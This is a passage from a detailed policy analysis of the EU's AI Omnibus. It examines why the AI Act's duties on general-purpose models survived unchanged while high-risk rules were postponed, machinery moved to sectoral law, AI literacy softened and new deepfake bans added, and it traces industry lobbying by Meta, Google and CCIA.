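That protection ended on 2 August, however. Lawmakers could still have suspended the duties, but it would have been simpler to postpone the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the same day as most of the high-risk duties. Postponing those powers would have given developers much of the relief of a clock-stop without changing any rule that already applied. The Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties but not the start of its enforcement powers.

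The condition Virkkunen set in June, that standards and guidelines be ready, fits the outcome better. By November they were ready for the model rules but not for most of the high-risk rules. Her condition is more convincing than an explanation produced afterwards because she set it five months before the proposal, when the Code was late too and nobody knew how either set of rules would fare.

Yet the Commission had some influence over whether the model rules passed. Private standards bodies write the high-risk standards, and the Commission can press them but cannot do the work for them, whereas its own AI Office ran the drafting of the Code. In early July the Commission was reportedly considering delaying the Code to the end of 2025. Had it done so, the model duties would have started without the main tool for meeting them, and the case for including them in the omnibus would have been much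 stronger. The Code's publication three weeks before the deadline, which was partly the Commission's choice, removed the best public argument for delaying the model duties.

### Motives behind the statements

Lock-in hardly appears in this public debate. No government or commissioner argued that the model duties should stay because developers had already invested in them or because other jurisdictions had copied them. The closest argument is in Roccia's account of the case against a pause, which includes the point that many organisations were already building programmes to govern their use of AI. That point concerned the Act as a whole, and Roccia added that organisations were building these programmes because their business required it.

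The fact that officials did not mention lock-in counts against it as an argument that persuaded people, but much less against it as a cause. If developers had little to gain from a delay because they would do the work anyway, they would have asked for less, and no official would have needed to mention lock-in. The absence of the large American developers from the July letter is little support for this explanation, because the letter came from European companies. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had told the Commission in June that the August deadline for the model rules left too little time.

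The Commission had no single motive. Kai Zenner, head of office to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, told Andrews in June that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps "fighting against each other". When an institution is divided, its spokesperson states what it can agree on, and the text of the law is the easiest thing to agree on. The Commission also had a reason for caution that nobody would have given at a press conference, since von der Leyen faced a no-confidence vote in Parliament the following week.

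The Commission's use of the powers it could exercise alone is more informative. When the omnibus came out, CCIA welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules but complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise the "outdated" compute threshold for systemic-risk models. The Commission could have raised it without the omnibus, through a delegated act subject only to a veto. That would have released some developers from the systemic-risk duties without reopening Article 55, but the Commission left the threshold unchanged.

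## What the legislative documents show about the model duties

The AI Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act unchanged from 2024. These articles classify general-purpose models and set out their developers' duties. The Omnibus did change Article 56, in the same chapter, by removing one of the Commission's powers over codes of practice. Elsewhere in the Act, it gave the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models.

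### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament assigned it jointly to its internal market and consumer protection committee and its civil liberties committee. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) lists Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as the rapporteurs, the members who steer a law through Parliament. McNamara was the Irish member who had told the IAPP conference that he could accept a short delay.

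The committees adopted their amendments on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and its negotiators began trilogues with the Council. They had expected to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over Annex I delayed them. Annex I lists the EU product laws that help decide which AI components count as high-risk.

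The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

These votes were on the whole package, so they do not measure support for the model duties. The duties also do not explain why abstentions rose from 23 to 174 between the two plenary votes. Neither version cut the duties, so a member who wanted cuts had the same reason to object both times.

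The table follows the provisions that matter most to model developers through three versions of the text.

| Provision | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 51–55: classification and duties | No change | No change | No change |
| Article 56(6): codes of practice | Announces the end of the power to give a code general validity, but does not delete it | Same aim, with more authorities consulted | Deletes the power |
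| Article 75: systems built on a developer's own model | AI Office becomes the only supervisor | AI Office supervises, but not exclusively | AI Office is the only supervisor, with exceptions |
| Articles 88–94 and 101: supervision and fines for model developers | No change | No change | Recitals announce no change |
| Article 111(3): extra time for older models | No change | No change | Recitals announce no change |
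| Article 113: starting dates | Delays high-risk rules, with the date depending on standards and other tools | Delays high-risk rules to fixed dates | Delays high-risk rules to fixed dates |

### What the Commission chose to reopen

The European Commission based the changes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on problems raised in its consultations. A first round in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a second in the autumn drew 513, and a panel of small companies added 106. The proposal's opening memorandum lists the missing authorities and standards for high-risk systems as the main problems. It mentions the Code of Practice only as one of the tools that had made the Act clearer.

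The memorandum is the Commission's own summary and may omit complaints about the model duties. CCIA Europe had complained about them in June 2025.

The Commission did not prepare a formal impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and concerned rules that politicians had already agreed. Deleting the systemic-risk duties would have been hard to describe that way, so the Commission would have had to compare policy options and defend its view of the risks in public. But it also used the word "technical" for a delay of more than a year to the high-risk rules. It could probably have done the same for a short delay to the enforcement of the model duties, even if not for their repeal.

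The Commission could have proposed delaying its powers over model developers by adding one more line to Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates. It was already amending that article to add two points, one for the high-risk rules and one for changes to other EU laws. Since its lawyers were working on the list of dates that governs the model duties, it is very unlikely that they overlooked those duties.

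Article 111 gives extra time to products already on the market. The Commission clarified this extra time for high-risk systems and added a period for labelling AI-generated content, but it did not change the grace period for older general-purpose models in Article 111(3).

The final law likewise neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

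Neither the Commission's memorandum nor the final recitals mention developers' investments or foreign laws as a reason for keeping the model duties. This omission is only weak evidence against lock-in, because lawmakers use these texts to justify changes and rarely to explain why they kept a provision.

All the duties in the chapter on general-purpose models survived, including the duty to have a copyright policy, which has no counterpart in California's SB 53. If foreign laws had been the main reason the duties survived, the copyright duty should have been easier to cut than the duty to assess severe risks.

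### The Commission's lost power over codes of practice

Since 27 July 2026 the Commission has no longer had the power, under Article 56(6), to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU. The Act did not explain what general validity would mean for a developer that had refused to sign. The Commission might have tried to hold such a developer to the Code, or at least to use the Code as the official standard for judging its conduct.

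The European Commission made a mistake in the first draft of this change. It said in a recital that it would remove the power, but its amendment replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), and the power was in the second. If Parliament and the Council had adopted the proposal as written, the power would have remained. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces the whole paragraph, which removes the power.

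The lawmakers explained in recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, so a code does not need formal approval. This supports the narrower view of what a company gains by signing a code. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this, but the second reference is apparently an error for Article 55(2), which covers developers of systemic-risk models. Article 54 concerns the representatives that developers outside the EU must appoint.

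The new paragraph also changes who assesses a code. The 2024 text gave the task jointly to the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission now decides alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Parliament had wanted the Commission to consider other authorities' views too, but the final text does not require this.

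The omnibus did not amend Article 56(9), so the Commission can still set common rules to replace a code that proves inadequate. However, it can no longer extend a successful code to companies that did not sign it.

The change removed one way of putting pressure on developers outside the Code, though it left the requirements of Article 55 as they were. The Commission had proposed the change itself, which does not fit well with the idea that it protected the model rules to keep all its powers over developers.

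### More supervision of developers' own products

The changes to Article 75 support that idea better. The article covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both. The 2024 text let the AI Office supervise these systems but did not make it their only supervisor.

The Commission proposed to give the AI Office exclusive responsibility, except for AI in regulated products, and to put the office in charge of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It argued that companies would have one regulator to deal with and that national authorities were struggling to find specialists. It estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could be moved from elsewhere in the Commission.

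Parliament was less willing to exclude national authorities. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) removes the word "exclusively" and would let a national authority act against a platform based in its country if the Commission had not opened a case. It also extends the proposal to cover companies in the same group. Without that change, a developer might have avoided the AI Office's supervision by placing its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

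The final regulation combines the two approaches. The AI Office again has exclusive responsibility, including where the model and the system come from different companies within the same undertaking. National authorities still supervise some systems, particularly in sectors with their own specialised supervisors. The AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. National authorities would still supervise the Lyon firm's recruitment tool, because another company developed the model.

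The regulation also sets out the AI Office's powers and limits their use, whereas the Commission had proposed to define them later through an implementing act. The powers include requests for information, on-site inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalties. The Commission can still adopt implementing acts on procedural matters such as limitation periods and access to the file. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system, the office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why.

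These new powers concern AI systems, while the AI Office's powers over models come from Articles 88 to 94 and the fines for model developers from Article 101. In practice, supervision of the two will overlap because the companies with the most capable models also sell some of the most widely used products built on them. The European Commission expected this overlap to help its staff evaluate both models and systems.

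The expansion fits the prediction that rules under the AI Office would stay or grow if the Commission was protecting its own role. But it is not clear evidence of that motive, because large developers also gain from having one supervisor for their own products, and governments may have been glad to hand over work they lacked the staff to do.

### Permission to use sensitive data

The original Act let providers of high-risk AI systems, in exceptional cases, find and correct bias using personal data that EU privacy law specially protects, such as data about ethnicity, health or religion. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that develop or use other AI systems and models.

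A model developer might want to check, for example, whether its model gives worse medical answers to people from one ethnic group. It may use records of real people's ethnicity for this only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the records, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

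The wording became stricter during the negotiations. The Commission had proposed to allow such processing where it was "necessary and proportionate". The final text requires strict necessity and allows it only for biases likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. It also makes clear that Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The article therefore gives model developers a small relief from privacy law and does not change their duties under Articles 53 and 55.

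### Parliament's demands on model developers

None of the amendments that Parliament adopted in March would have deleted or postponed a model duty or raised the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Several would have required more of model developers or of their supervisor.

The most important one concerned companies that build high-risk systems on somebody else's model. The European Parliament wanted to require model developers to cooperate closely with these companies, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give reasonable access for testing. A companion amendment would have allowed fines for breaking these obligations. The Lyon firm can already demand information from the American developer under Article 53, but these rules would also have let it ask for access to run its own tests.

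The negotiators kept the list but did not apply it to model developers. Under the final Article 25(2), the duty falls on the original provider of an AI system that another company turns into a high-risk one.

Model developers appear instead in Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The final text adds "AI model" to the things a supplier might provide. The 2024 text already implied that models were covered, since it excluded general-purpose models from the exemption for open-source components, so the addition mostly removes doubt. The omnibus delayed this part of the Act, so model developers will not have to sign such agreements before December 2027.

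In another amendment, Parliament agreed to lower the cap on some fines for small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. It excluded developers of systemic-risk models from this relief. The exclusion would have had little practical effect, because the lower cap applied to fines under Article 99, while fines for breaking the model duties come from Article 101. It would have mattered only when such a developer broke another part of the Act, for instance as the seller of a high-risk system. Even so, the exclusion shows that Parliament did not want developers of the most capable models to benefit from a relief for growing companies.

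In a non-binding recital, Parliament also called for the AI Office to keep organised records of its communications with companies that develop or use systemic-risk models. The negotiators dropped that sentence but kept a recital calling on the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent specialist staff.

These amendments suggest that the lack of a chance to cut the model duties was not the only reason Parliament kept them. Most members were willing to ask somewhat more of model developers in the same text that gave makers of high-risk systems more time. The negotiators then dropped or softened several of the additional demands, so the outcome was closer to the status quo than to Parliament's position.

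### What governments raised in the Council

The Council worked from a series of compromise texts written by its presidency, which Cyprus held in the first half of 2026. The presidency sent out the second text on 18 February and asked for written comments by 26 February. Twenty-one of the 27 governments replied, and their answers are in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

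Seven governments began with general comments: Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Slovenia. None raised the model duties in those comments. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the omnibus's main objective, and it welcomed fixed dates for the high-risk rules. Ireland also wanted fixed dates. Germany mostly referred to papers it had submitted earlier, including one from October 2025.

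General comments show a government's priorities and omit many of its detailed requests. They therefore suggest that the model duties were not a leading concern for these seven governments, but they do not show that no government wanted a change. The final text is firmer evidence on that point, because any such request did not win agreement from the other governments and Parliament.

In one comment, Ireland asked the presidency to consider a German suggestion to extend the Article 113(b) deadline for organising national supervision, which had passed on 2 August 2025, or to hold off legal action against governments that had missed it. The same provision sets the starting date of the model duties. At least two governments were therefore willing to consider moving a date that had already passed. They wanted the extra time for themselves, but their suggestion weakens the argument that lawmakers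 could not touch the model duties because those duties already applied.

### How far the proposal controlled the agenda

The Commission left Articles 51 to 55 out of its proposal, which made the duties harder to cut because doing so would now require an amendment.

Besides the Council's need for unanimity to override the Commission, other legal limits applied to what could be added. Parliament's rules require amendments to relate to the text under discussion. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if amendments would distort it enough to defeat its purpose. The Commission could have argued that this ruling covered deleting the systemic-risk duties, since it had presented the omnibus as a way to simplify the Act without reducing protection.

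Lawmakers added a good deal despite these limits. The Commission's proposal contained no new bans, but the final regulation prohibits certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Spain had proposed a new ban in the Council, and Parliament adopted its own version in March. The final regulation also amends the EU's machinery law, which the Commission had not proposed to change.

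Some member states in the Council of the European Union resisted these additions. Belgium supported the aim of the Spanish proposal but did not want it to slow the omnibus down, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' opinion on including it. Finland opposed anything that might complicate the negotiations, "such as adding new prohibited practices", because companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply. The ban still became law because it had broad support. A cut to safety duties on the most capable models would probably have been more divisive.

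The deadline of 2 August 2026 may have protected the model duties more than the legal limits did. If the omnibus had not entered into force before that date, the high-risk duties would have started on their original dates. Governments and manufacturers that wanted the delay therefore had a reason to avoid other disputes, even if they had some sympathy with the model developers. The disagreement over Annex I had already pushed the deal past its expected date, and a second dispute over Article 55 could have prevented the delay they wanted most. No government gave this as its reason for leaving the model duties alone, but Finland's objection to the new bans relied on the same reasoning.

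The deadline put pressure on the Commission too. Withdrawing the proposal in the spring would have brought back the original high-risk dates and left companies without the standards they needed. This made its threat to withdraw less credible than it had been in November, particularly as a response to a modest change such as delaying its enforcement powers by a few months.

Delaying enforcement of the model duties would also have faced the fewest procedural obstacles. Article 113 was already open, so an amendment to its dates would clearly have related to the text. Parliament replaced the Commission's flexible timetable for the high-risk rules in that article with fixed dates, but did not add a delay for enforcement of the model duties. Control of the agenda helps explain why nobody repealed Article 55, but it explains much less well why the Commission's enforcement powers still started on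 time.

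## Comparing the provisions that were changed with those that were not

Lawmakers negotiated several other parts of the AI Act alongside the model duties and under the same deadline, but treated them differently. The table compares the systemic-risk duties with four of these provisions. A foreign counterpart is a law with a broadly similar duty that another jurisdiction had adopted by November 2025, even if its scope was narrower.

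| Provision | Already applying in November 2025 | Compliance tool ready | Whom it binds | Foreign counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Yes, since August 2025, but no fines before August 2026 | Yes, the Code of Practice | A few developers, mostly American | Partly: California | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties | No, due in August 2026 and August 2027 | No, standards late | Makers and business users of AI in many sectors | Partly: Colorado, South Korea | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028; machinery moved to its own law |
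| Labelling of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | No, due in August 2026 | No, code unfinished | Companies offering generative AI, including the large model developers | Yes: China, California | Start date kept; older systems got until 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes, since February 2025 | Only examples and informal advice | Every company that makes AI systems or uses them at work | No close one | Softened |
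| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes, Commission guidelines | Anyone who sells AI systems or uses them professionally | Partly: Texas | Existing bans kept, two added |

Similar laws abroad do little to explain which provisions the EU changed and which it left alone. Colorado and South Korea had both adopted rules for AI in sensitive uses, but the EU still postponed its own. Colorado was a weak example, though, because it had just postponed its law too.

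### The high-risk postponement

The omnibus delayed the start of the high-risk duties by 16 months for systems in the listed sensitive areas and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. In recital 40, EU lawmakers repeated the Commission's reasons for the delay: late standards and guidance, and missing national authorities.

Without a harmonised standard, a company must decide for itself what adequate accuracy or human oversight means for its product, and defend that decision to an inspector. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025) reported that the standards were officially due that August, but that the committee drafting them expected the first no earlier than mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026.

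Standards are voluntary, however, and Caroli (2025) argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the duties could legally have started without them, since companies can show compliance in other ways. Caroli, who worked on the Act for Parliament, considers the missing national authorities the bigger problem because the law needs someone to enforce it. Organisations to check products were also scarce. According to DIGITALEUROPE, only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to apply for the right to assess AI under the Act.

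When harmonised standards are late, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. DIGITALEUROPE wanted this power deleted, arguing that it discouraged companies from investing in the standards process. The Commission kept the power but had no specifications ready in time. Readiness therefore depended partly on the Commission, as it did with the Code of Practice.

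The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Caroli pointed out that this gave companies a reason to delay the standards. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates, which removed that incentive but also ruled out an earlier start.

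Caroli also noted that the Commission could have changed the dates in a separate short law, which might have passed within a couple of months. Manufacturers would then have had their delay early in 2026, and the rest of the omnibus could have continued without the August deadline, leaving more time for a dispute over the model duties.

For some products the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type are covered too. If the Lyon firm launches its recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can go on selling the tool to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however,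 must comply by August 2030. Soares (2026) warned of the exemption in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the talks were under way.

Model developers have no such exemption: their grace period for older models ends in August 2027, whether or not the models change.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct control

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, alongside each product's own safety law. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only once the Commission has written them into the product's own law. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

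DIGITALEUROPE had asked in June 2025 for all Section A products to move. The Commission left this out of its November proposal, but the idea gained support over the winter. In February 2026, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlapped with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. DIGITALEUROPE later led a letter from more than 50 European and national associations. In March, Parliament voted to move all 12 laws in Section A.

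German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised on 19 April at the Hannover Messe, the country's main industrial fair, that he would push, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Four days later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* that most other governments still opposed moving AI rules into sectoral laws.

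The talks on 28 April failed after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Vulcan Consulting's *Agreement on AI rules changes* attributes the failure to a disagreement inside the German government. On the morning of 6 May, the member states' ambassadors backed the German position, and the negotiators reached a deal that night.

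Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, called it "a major battle". In Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Kokalari denied that the change was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained. Both Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had asked for the change, according to a Reuters story excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws but succeeded with only one.

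Machinery makers will still face some AI requirements. The Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for other products. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups, objects that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias or the monitoring of workers.

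Estimates of what the manufacturers gained vary widely. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. The figure comes from a study by the German AI Association and the institute of General Catalyst, the investment firm behind the July 2025 letter. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission's original impact assessment put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000. The Commission has since conceded that several of its estimates may have been too low.

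The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in any regulated product counts as high-risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper, software that optimises a factory's energy use will normally fall outside the definition if a failure only wastes energy, while software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down remains inside it.

The machinery campaign suggests how much support an unplanned cut needed. The leader of the EU's largest economy and manufacturers in many member states backed it, and Parliament wanted to go much further. Even so, it succeeded only at the last moment and for one product law. Bertuzzi's list of the issues still open in late April included deepfake bans, governance powers, grace periods and test environments, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The developers of these models had no comparable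 supporter in the final talks, which supports the explanation that the duties survived because they affected few companies and little of European industry.

### Labelling of AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It binds many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, so it can be compared with the systemic-risk duties, which bind some of the same developers. In November 2025 the systemic-risk duties already applied and had a finished code of practice, while the marking duty was still nine months from applying and had no finished code.

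The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 six extra months to comply with the labelling duty, and CCIA Europe asked for twelve. Lawmakers settled on four months, until 2 December 2026, and gave newer systems no extra time. In *AI Omnibus*, a statement from the day of the deal, CCIA Europe complained that the labelling code and guidelines were still pending and would probably arrive around the time the duty took effect.

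Large developers therefore got a short delay for the rule that lacked a finished code of practice, but no delay for the rules that already had one. This is what we would expect if lawmakers cared about whether companies had the means to comply. It also shows that they were willing to give large American companies some relief, as long as it was small and had a practical justification.

But readiness does not explain the length of the delay. The high-risk duties also lacked a tool and had not yet taken effect, and lawmakers postponed them by at least a year for both old and new systems. Part of the difference may be practical, since marking an image is simpler than certifying a medical device. European officials told Agence Europe that the technical solutions for marking should be ready by June 2026. Politics probably mattered too, because deepfakes had become a public scandal by the spring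 of 2026 and European manufacturers had little to gain from a longer delay.

Lock-in is another possible reason for the short delay, because some developers were already marking their output. Google, for instance, had been putting invisible watermarks in some AI-generated images since 2023. Yet CCIA asked for a one-year grace period on behalf of an industry that included Google. An association has to speak for its least prepared members, so the request is little evidence of what Google itself wanted. It does show that existing practice at a leading company did not stop the industry from asking for relief.

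### AI literacy

The original Article 4 required every company that makes AI systems or uses them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff understood AI well enough for their work. Nine months after that duty took effect, the Commission proposed to drop it and have the Commission and national governments encourage training instead.

The Commission's reason was cost. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the Commission expected its changes to the Act to save companies up to €429.5 million a year. The literacy change accounted for €222.75 million of this, just over half and more than the highest estimate for the high-risk delay. It would save each company only a little, but it covered so many companies that it suited the Commission's targets for cutting administrative burdens.

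The EU's data protection authorities, consumer groups and doctors opposed the proposal. Caroli remarked that even companies building AI would no longer need to understand it. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission defended the change to member states partly by pointing out that companies using high-risk systems would still have a duty.

The final text is a compromise. Companies must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A firm that offers its recruiters a sensible course has probably met this duty, even if some recruiters learn little from it.

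Lawmakers softened the AI literacy duty even though it had been in force for longer than the duties for general-purpose models. This weakens the argument that the model duties survived because they already applied. National authorities could not enforce the literacy duty before August 2026, and the Commission could not enforce the model duties before then either.

A defender of the timing explanation could fairly reply that the model duties had a detailed code as well as a start date in the past, whereas companies had only informal advice on literacy. But in recital 8 the lawmakers justified changing the literacy duty on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones, not on the grounds that companies lacked guidance. Neither reason applies easily to Article 55, which covers a handful of companies that can afford to train the largest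 models.

The lock-in explanation also fits the change to the AI literacy duty, since most companies had probably spent little on AI training to comply with the Act, and few foreign laws required it. The explanation based on the number and nationality of the companies fits equally well. The change is therefore evidence against the timing explanation, but it does not favour either of the other two.

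### The new prohibitions

Lawmakers left the Act's original bans unchanged and added two, one on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images of real people and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The immediate cause was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had generated sexualised images of real people on the social network X. Lawmakers therefore extended the bans beyond apps built for this purpose. A company also breaks the law by selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. According to Recital 12, suitable safeguards include training the system to refuse such requests and filtering its output.

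EDRi and its partners accept that the harm is serious but argue that lawmakers should have used the regular review of the list of bans already provided for in Article 112 of the Act, which allows time for consultation. They also fear that a hurried definition will lead companies to block lawful material.

The omnibus added an obligation for developers of image generators, so a law meant to reduce burdens became stricter where the public could see a specific harm. Concern about powerful AI could have protected Article 55 in a similar way, but the evidence for that is indirect. Outrage over abusive images is different from concern about biological weapons or loss of control, and only the outrage is documented as a cause of the changes.

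### How far five provisions can separate the explanations

We can describe each provision by four yes-or-no features: whether it already applied, whether a tool was ready, whether it bound few companies, and whether it had a foreign counterpart. These features allow 16 combinations, and five provisions can cover at most five of them.

The features also tend to occur together. Except for AI literacy, the rules in the table that had a tool were the same ones that had started to apply. Only the systemic-risk duties bind just a few companies, so we cannot tell from the table whether lawmakers would have spared a rule that had a finished code but burdened thousands of European firms. The most useful missing case is a rule that bound the same few developers and had started to apply without a code.

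The five outcomes were also not independent, because negotiators settled them in one bargain. A concession on machinery may have made some negotiators more willing to accept a short grace period for labelling. The table also has no column for what companies had already invested in compliance, the feature that matters most for lock-in.

The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for confirming one. Of the three provisions already in force, lawmakers left one alone, softened one and extended one, so being in force did not decide the outcome. The labelling duty was unready but did not receive a long delay, so being unready did not guarantee one.

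### Verdicts on the AI Omnibus

Civil-society groups mostly saw the omnibus as a retreat. EDRi and its partners called it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and urged Parliament to reject it. They argue that it taught companies to treat the period between a law's adoption and its application as a second chance to defeat the law. The high-risk rules fit that description well. But the omnibus also changed the AI literacy duty, which had already taken effect, so rules remain at risk even after they apply.

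The groups reported one partial success. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that are used in a sensitive area but that the companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but reduced the information companies must provide. None of the ten points in the groups' assessment covers the duties on general-purpose models, which suggests that even critics looking for a rollback found none there.

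Industry groups disagreed about how much they had won. DIGITALEUROPE celebrated the machinery change as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", but regretted that medical devices stayed in Section A. In *AI Act Omnibus*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed "concrete relief" and asked for more. CCIA called the high-risk delay the "bare minimum" and objected to keeping registration. The wider simplification programme drew similar complaints. Many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that Politico interviewed found it slow and complicated, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

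These reactions partly reflect what each group gained. Machinery makers got a structural change. CCIA's members, many of them large American technology companies, got four more months for labelling and the same delay to the high-risk rules as everyone else. Both sides also had a reason to sound dissatisfied, because the Commission was already planning a broader review of EU digital law.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo takes a third view in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which is that the EU mostly gave itself more time. Raposo argues that the Act's main faults lie in its design. For example, a single set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a later deadline does not make that easier. This describes the high-risk delay well but understates the machinery transfer and the weaker literacy duty, which changed what companies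 have to do. Raposo makes an exception for the ban on non-consensual sexual images, praising it as a good rule that closes a real gap.

Raposo also considers the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations a design fault, because only a few leading developers can say with confidence whether a model exceeds it. This objection is weakened by the fact that those are largely the developers the threshold is meant to identify. The EU did not postpone their duties either.

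## What companies and trade associations asked for in writing

On 14 October, five weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, Meta asked it to delete the whole chapter on general-purpose models. The request was part of Meta's answer to the Commission's call for evidence on the coming package (Meta, 2025). Lawmakers left Articles 51 to 55 alone despite Meta's request.

Other companies and associations asked for less. Some wanted a pause, some wanted the systemic-risk threshold raised above 10^25 floating-point operations so that it would cover fewer models, and some concentrated on other rules. The content and timing of these requests help test the idea that developers had lost interest in repeal because they had already done the work of complying.

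### Who wrote the unsigned papers

Some of the papers carry no company's name. The Lobbyregister, the public register of lobbying at the German parliament, shows in *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2025) that Google's German subsidiary filed one of them, Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), and sent it to members of parliament on 23 October 2025.

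Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a set of draft amendments from December, is also unsigned. Estonia's justice ministry registered it on 18 December as an incoming letter from Meta, which identifies Meta as the author.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a mid-2025 paper in the German register, has no known author. Meta probably did not write it, because the paper argues that the licence for Meta's Llama 4 does not meet the Act's definition of open source, and on that view Meta would lose an exemption. The paper also asks for favourable treatment of platforms that host other companies' models, which suggests that a large cloud provider wrote it, but more than one company fits that description.

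The table sorts the papers by date and by what they ask for on the model duties.

| Date | Author | Kind of demand | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unknown (*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*) | Raise the threshold | 10^26, plus extra time for companies that sign the Code |
| June 2025 | CCIA Europe | More time | Called the August 2025 start too early |
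| 14 October 2025 | Meta | Delete | Pause the whole Act first |
| October 2025 | Google | Raise the threshold | 10^26, plus a way to catch capable models below it |
| November 2025 | CCIA Europe | Raise the threshold | Regretted that the Commission had not done so |
| December 2025 | Meta | Pause | Until August 2028 |
| January 2026 | CCIA Europe | None among its main requests | Concentrated on high-risk dates, labelling and enforcement |
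| March 2026 | Meta (2026) | Pause | Then "reconsider" the chapter |

Among these companies and associations, only Meta asked for deletion. CCIA Europe represented both Meta and Google, and the higher threshold it requested fell between their positions. By January 2026, when it published eight recommendations for the omnibus, it was focused on other issues.

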